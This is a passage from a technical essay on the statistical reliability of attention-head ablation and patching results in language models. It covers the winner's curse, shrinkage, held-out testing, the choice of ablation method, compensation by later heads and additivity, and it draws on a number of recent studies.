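When four heads are active, the top set is identified with certainty, but the ranking of the remaining heads is almost uninformative. If the effects are instead normally distributed, the overall ranking is informative, although the top four heads change from run to run.

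Standard errors for individual heads help tell these cases apart. In the first case, each active head's estimate is about 10 standard errors from zero. The highest estimate among the 140 inactive heads is typically about 2.6 standard errors above zero, which would look significant if the researcher had tested only that head. About seven inactive heads would pass an ordinary 5% test. A threshold of 3.6 standard errors keeps the chance of even one false positive among 144 heads below 5%.

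To compare two heads, a researcher needs the standard error of the difference between their effects. Since both heads normally get the same prompts, the best way to estimate it is to subtract one effect from the other on each prompt and measure how much the differences vary. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows a rough comparison across five separately trained copies of a network rather than across prompts. The network is a small transformer with 16 heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Zero ablation of the two most important heads had average effects of 1.491 and 1.469, with standard deviations of 0.051 and 0.054 across the copies. If the two effects vary independently, the difference of 0.022 has a standard error of about 0.033. Both heads clearly matter, but the data do not show which matters more.

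Researchers should also report the reliability without the heads that have the largest effects. In the example with four active heads, it would fall from 0.73 to zero. They should use separate prompts to choose which heads to leave out. Leaving out the heads with the highest average over both halves would bias the reliability of the remaining heads downwards, because it tends to discard heads whose errors were positive in both.

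### Why the top heads' effects are too large

A head can rank highly because its true effect is large or because its error happened to be positive. The top heads' estimates are therefore too high on average if the same prompts are used to select the heads and to measure their effects. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments with several treatments, calls this the winner's curse.

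In the example with four active heads, suppose a researcher reports the top ten heads. The list will contain the four active heads and the six inactive heads with the largest positive errors. Those six have true effects of zero, but their estimates will average about 0.21 logits. As a result, the average effect of the ten will appear to be about 0.53 logits, when it is really 0.40.

One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average of all heads. If $\bar{x}$ is that average and $\rho$ is the reliability, the adjusted effect is

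$$\tilde{\theta}_h = \bar{x} + \rho\,(x_h - \bar{x}).$$

If the reliability is 0.80 and the average effect is 0.02 logits, a head with an estimate of 0.50 has an adjusted effect of 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.48, or about 0.40. This is also the best prediction of the head's estimate on new prompts, if the true effects and the noise are both roughly normal and all heads are equally noisy.

The distribution of head effects is usually far from normal, and shrinkage then does the most harm to the estimates for the heads researchers care about most. In the example with four active heads, it would reduce an accurate estimate of 1.00 to 0.74. It would reduce the largest estimate for an inactive head only from 0.26 to 0.20, though the true effect is zero. Shrinkage cuts the mean squared error across all 144 heads by 27%, but raises it more than sevenfold for the four active heads. A model with a large group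 of inactive heads and a small group of active ones would avoid this by leaving estimates near 1 almost unchanged and moving 0.26 to practically zero. However, such a model needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a single sample of 144 heads gives little information about the few in the tail.

Measuring the selected heads again on new prompts avoids the problem without any such assumption. *Valuing Winners* calls this sample splitting: one part of the data is used to select the winner and the other to estimate its value. Because each step uses only part of the data, the confidence interval is wider and the risk of selecting the wrong winner is greater. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the two parts and averaging the results. But if different heads are selected from the two parts, the average is an estimate for the selection procedure, not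 for any particular set of heads.

### Huang's test on held-out prompts

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, by Juli Huang of Stanford University, shows how much more than a reliable ranking a researcher needs to make claims about particular heads. In the main task, copying, GPT-2 small received four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang wrote a program to generate 200 of these prompts and split them evenly into a discovery set and a held-out set before measuring any effects. Huang measured a head's effect as the drop in the log-probability of the correct word after zero-ablating that head.

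The effects on the discovery and held-out sets had a rank correlation of 0.974. The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery set were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. On the held-out set, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which corresponds to cutting its probability by about a third.

Huang then compared this average with two sets of controls. The table gives the range containing the middle 90% of 1,000 random draws of five heads.

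| Heads | Average effect on held-out prompts | Range of control draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control draw matched the selected heads, so the p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. Comparing within layers matters because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a change can affect everything downstream. The result shows that these heads matter more for copying than other heads in the same layers.

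This result does not show that the heads are specialised for copying. Huang also removed the heads while GPT-2 small answered addition problems, and subtracted the effect on addition from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, so removing one of the heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 on average. Random sets of five heads gave differences of −0.130 to 0.163, and the p-value was 0.078. Huang had committed to reporting a larger run with 500 prompts per task, whatever the outcome. In that run the heads again had much larger effects than the controls, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

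In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the same procedure gave a rank correlation of 0.957 and a clear difference between the tasks (0.492, with a p-value of 0.001). The rankings were almost equally repeatable in the two models, but only DistilGPT2 showed evidence of specialisation. The negative result for GPT-2 small is not final either, because the experiment used only one control task, which GPT-2 small never got right, and one division into discovery and held-out prompts.

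Huang also separates reliability from validity, which is whether a number measures the effect the researcher says it measures. Huang found that existing zero-ablation code, which was supposed to remove single heads, instead zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. The effects from this faulty version had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones in GPT-2 small and 0.001 in DistilGPT2.

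Huang does not report how well the faulty method's effects repeat on new prompts. The effects may well be highly repeatable, because the program zeroes the same part of the output each time it tests a given head, and some parts probably matter more than others. If so, a researcher who checked only the split-half correlation could mistake a programming error for a precise measurement. Huang published the effects from both methods on both sets of prompts, so anyone could calculate the missing value. A researcher could catch the error directly by testing that the chosen head's output is zero before the mixing step and that the other heads' outputs are unchanged.

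### Different interventions give different repeatable answers

Two researchers with correct code can get repeatable effects for the same heads and still disagree about which heads matter, because they measured different things.

**Zero and mean ablation.** Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several kinds of ablation on the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. One of these, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's predictions. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces the output with the one the component produces when the names in the sentence are changed. The table gives each method's rank correlation with this reference.

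| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.907 |

Noise in the reference is unlikely to explain the low value for zero ablation, since optimal ablation agreed closely with the same reference. Li and Janson's explanation is that ablation deletes information about the prompt and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that does the least damage on average. No other method that inserts a value unrelated to the prompt can do less, so any additional damage must come from spoofing. For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and mean ablation about three times as much.

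*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the different methods as different amounts of one intervention. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false statement. On the paper's scale, the true statement's value is a dose of +1, the false statement's value is a dose of −1, and the midpoint, 2, is a dose of 0. Mean ablation over the two statements sets the neuron to 2 and removes the difference between them. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −2, which is well past its value on the false statement. If the two activations had been 1 and −1, zero ablation would have been a dose of 0, so the same procedure can be mild for one component and severe for another.

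The choice between mean and zero ablation does not always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that are important for school mathematics problems. Mean ablation did about 90% as much damage as zero ablation, and the difference was smaller than the variation between samples of questions. But the five heads were all strong and were removed together, so this does not show that the two methods would rank all the heads in the same way.

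**Corruption type.** Zhang and Nanda's experiments suggest that swapping names and adding random noise flag different heads because noise disrupts the mechanism that the experiment is meant to locate. On ordinary indirect-object prompts, the name movers directed 58% of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the embedding of the repeated name, the name movers split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the values of the four heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to harm performance, although other evidence shows that it helps.

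Which heads a method finds also depends on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the giver's name, most of their methods missed two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first mention and the recipient's name instead, almost all the methods found all three.

**Output metric.** Measuring effects by the probability of the correct answer can hide heads that work against that answer, because a probability cannot fall below zero. With swapped names, the corrupted prompts gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of about 0.027. Patching head 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022, so the head went undetected, although its effect on the logit difference was clear. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced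 the starting probability to 0.0005, and this metric detected neither of the two known harmful heads. More prompts would have made the estimates of these small effects more precise without making the heads detectable.

Other comparisons of metrics give mixed results. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that two metrics highlighted the same heads in Llama-3.1-8B on an instruction-following task. One measured the change in the model's whole output distribution, and the other how closely an internal vector matched a reference. The evidence is a visual comparison of heat maps, which mainly shows agreement on the strongest heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), two output metrics selected sets of heads with a Jaccard overlap of only 7.5%, while the layers containing those heads overlapped by 42.4%. These sets came from a control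 experiment with random donor activations, so much of the disagreement may be noise.

**Greedy and distributional scores.** A greedy patching score records whether a patch restores the correct output under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A distributional score measures how much the patch changes the probabilities. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) used both to track the language model OLMo-3-7B through its training. The scores agreed for most components, but some heads, which the paper calls ghost heads, had high greedy scores and almost no effect on the probabilities.

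A near-tie between two answers could produce this pattern. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.31 and the right one 0.30, a patch that shifts 0.01 from the wrong answer to the right one changes the output but hardly changes the distribution. If such near-ties are common at some stage of training, the head will have a high greedy score on new prompts too. Ghost heads were most common just after the training objective changed, and became rarer within each phase. They also appeared in three families of models. Both scores may therefore be repeatable at a given stage of training, but a researcher who used only the greedy score would overestimate how much these heads contribute.

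### Compensation by later heads

When an experimenter removes a head, later parts of the network often change in ways that partly restore the output. Ordinary activation patching and ablation include this response in the measured effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. The 0.2 is the correct effect of removing this head alone, but it understates what the head contributes when the model runs normally.

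Some compensation requires no other head at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a scale factor that depends on its size. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scale factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else changes, the change in the correct token's logit is

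$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. With an original logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the result is 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. A 2% change in scale thus hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation they observed.

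Compensation adds noise to per-head estimates and also shifts their average. For a single head in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes larger than the head's original contribution. This makes estimates from a few prompts less reliable. Using more prompts averages out the variation but doesn't remove the average compensation, so estimates with a reliability close to 1 can still be large underestimates.

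Heads that can replace one another are the extreme case. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Each head's individual effect would be zero however many prompts were tested. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup component like this from one that does nothing.

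Gong and colleagues tested a remedy on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers changed the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. To find the backups, they measured each remaining head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ordinary single-head ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the method was not simply picking out heads that respond to any disturbance.

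Researchers disagree about how compensation works. Rushing and Nanda doubt that it has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of it comes from components that always oppose the removed signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. In four larger models, they found that the effects of 68 of 81 selected components changed roughly in proportion to the dose applied to one or two important neurons, and 52 of the 68 opposed those neurons. On the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. This is good evidence that the opposition is always present in these cases, but the 81 components don't represent the whole network, because the researchers picked them for having weights that favoured words such as "true" and "false".

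*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after zero ablation of ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve information from the prompt, compensation restored 0.97 logits. Part of this came from reduced opposition by heads that suppress copying, but 0.51 logits came from the combined response of the remaining heads and feed-forward layers. A similar experiment on Pythia-410M reduced the numerical precision of the heads' weights instead of switching the heads off, and the network still compensated, so the effect is not just an artefact of setting outputs to zero.

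### What a high reliability leaves open

A head can have a repeatable effect without anyone knowing what it does. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B by how much their removal affected the model's use of information in the prompt. Seven or eight of the top eight heads were the same in every fine-tuned version of the model. The two heads with the largest effects ranked 188th and 333rd out of 336 on a measure of induction, which is finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Induction is the obvious explanation for these effects, but it probably doesn't account for the two largest.

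A repeatable effect also does not show that a component is specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used gradient scores to find circuits for six tasks in five models. In the median case, 89% of the components in a single prompt's circuit also appeared in at least half of the task's other circuits. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. This is weaker evidence about heads, because most of it concerns feed-forward layers, which made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B.

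Li and Subramani also found that the choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Consistent errors in approximate scores could produce both repeatable circuits and disagreement between methods.

**Additivity.** The effect of removing or patching several heads together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) patched heads in Pythia-1B to undo a failure in which the labels in a prompt's examples override the meaning of the question. Patching the best single head restored 16.7% of the correct behaviour, and patching the best four together restored 87.6%. If the effects were additive, four heads could have restored at most 66.8%, four times the effect of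 the best one. Switching off the same heads did not remove the failure, so they were sufficient to correct it but not necessary for it.

The sum of separate effects can also be too large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) separately removed five induction heads, the rest of the group they belong to, and the whole group. In four models, the effects of the first two removals added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. A researcher who wants the effect of a set of heads therefore has to intervene on the whole set at once. Huang's average of 0.412 comes from removing five heads one at a time, so it does not show the effect of removing all five together.

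**Transfer.** New prompts from the same population test only whether an effect holds for that population. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used a stronger test on language models that change their answers in response to misleading cues. The experimenters ranked the heads using three types of cue, then patched the top eight on a fourth type. Such a test can support a claim about misleading cues in general rather than about one type.

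Results about heads transfer less well between models. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026) examined heads that retrieve facts from company filings in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within each model, removing the heads selected for one task also damaged the other tasks. The amount of damage each task's heads caused in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. How easily each task was damaged was more consistent across models, with 18% to 59% of the variation shared.

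Reliability measures how large the differences between heads are relative to noise, not how much of the model's behaviour the heads account for. In the earlier example, the reliability is 0.73 whatever the model's logit difference is. The four active heads may explain most of a logit difference of 5, but if the difference is 50, most of the explanation lies elsewhere, perhaps in the feed-forward layers. Measuring the heads' share requires an experiment that removes or preserves them as a group and compares the result with the full model.

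### When a claim about the top heads is safe

Noisy rankings can still be useful despite these limits. Many papers claim only that a small set of heads has unusually large effects, which can be true even when the order of all the other heads is random. In the example with four active heads, the same four would rank highest in practically every experiment. Pinier and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, where exact and approximate patching gave mostly the same top heads but not the same full ranking. The largest effects in Mazaheri's study also stayed significant in every donor pairing.

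Whether this defence works depends on the gap between the last head in the set and the first one outside it. Suppose the fifth head has an estimated effect of 0.30, the sixth has 0.24, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, with independent errors. The gap of 0.06 is then about twice its standard error of 0.028, so a claim about exactly these five heads is moderately safe. If the sixth head had an effect of 0.29, the choice between the two would be close to random, and a claim about "the top five" would have no clear basis. A researcher could instead report which heads stay in the set across repeated samples and treat the borderline ones as undecided.

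The claim also has to stay within what the experiment measured. A stable top set contains the heads whose individual removal has the largest effect under one kind of intervention and one metric. It can leave out every backup head, and intervening on its members can damage other abilities. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that intervening on the best single head in OLMo-2-7B lowered how often the model followed misleading cues from 58% to 48%, but also lowered its accuracy without cues from 100% to 83%.
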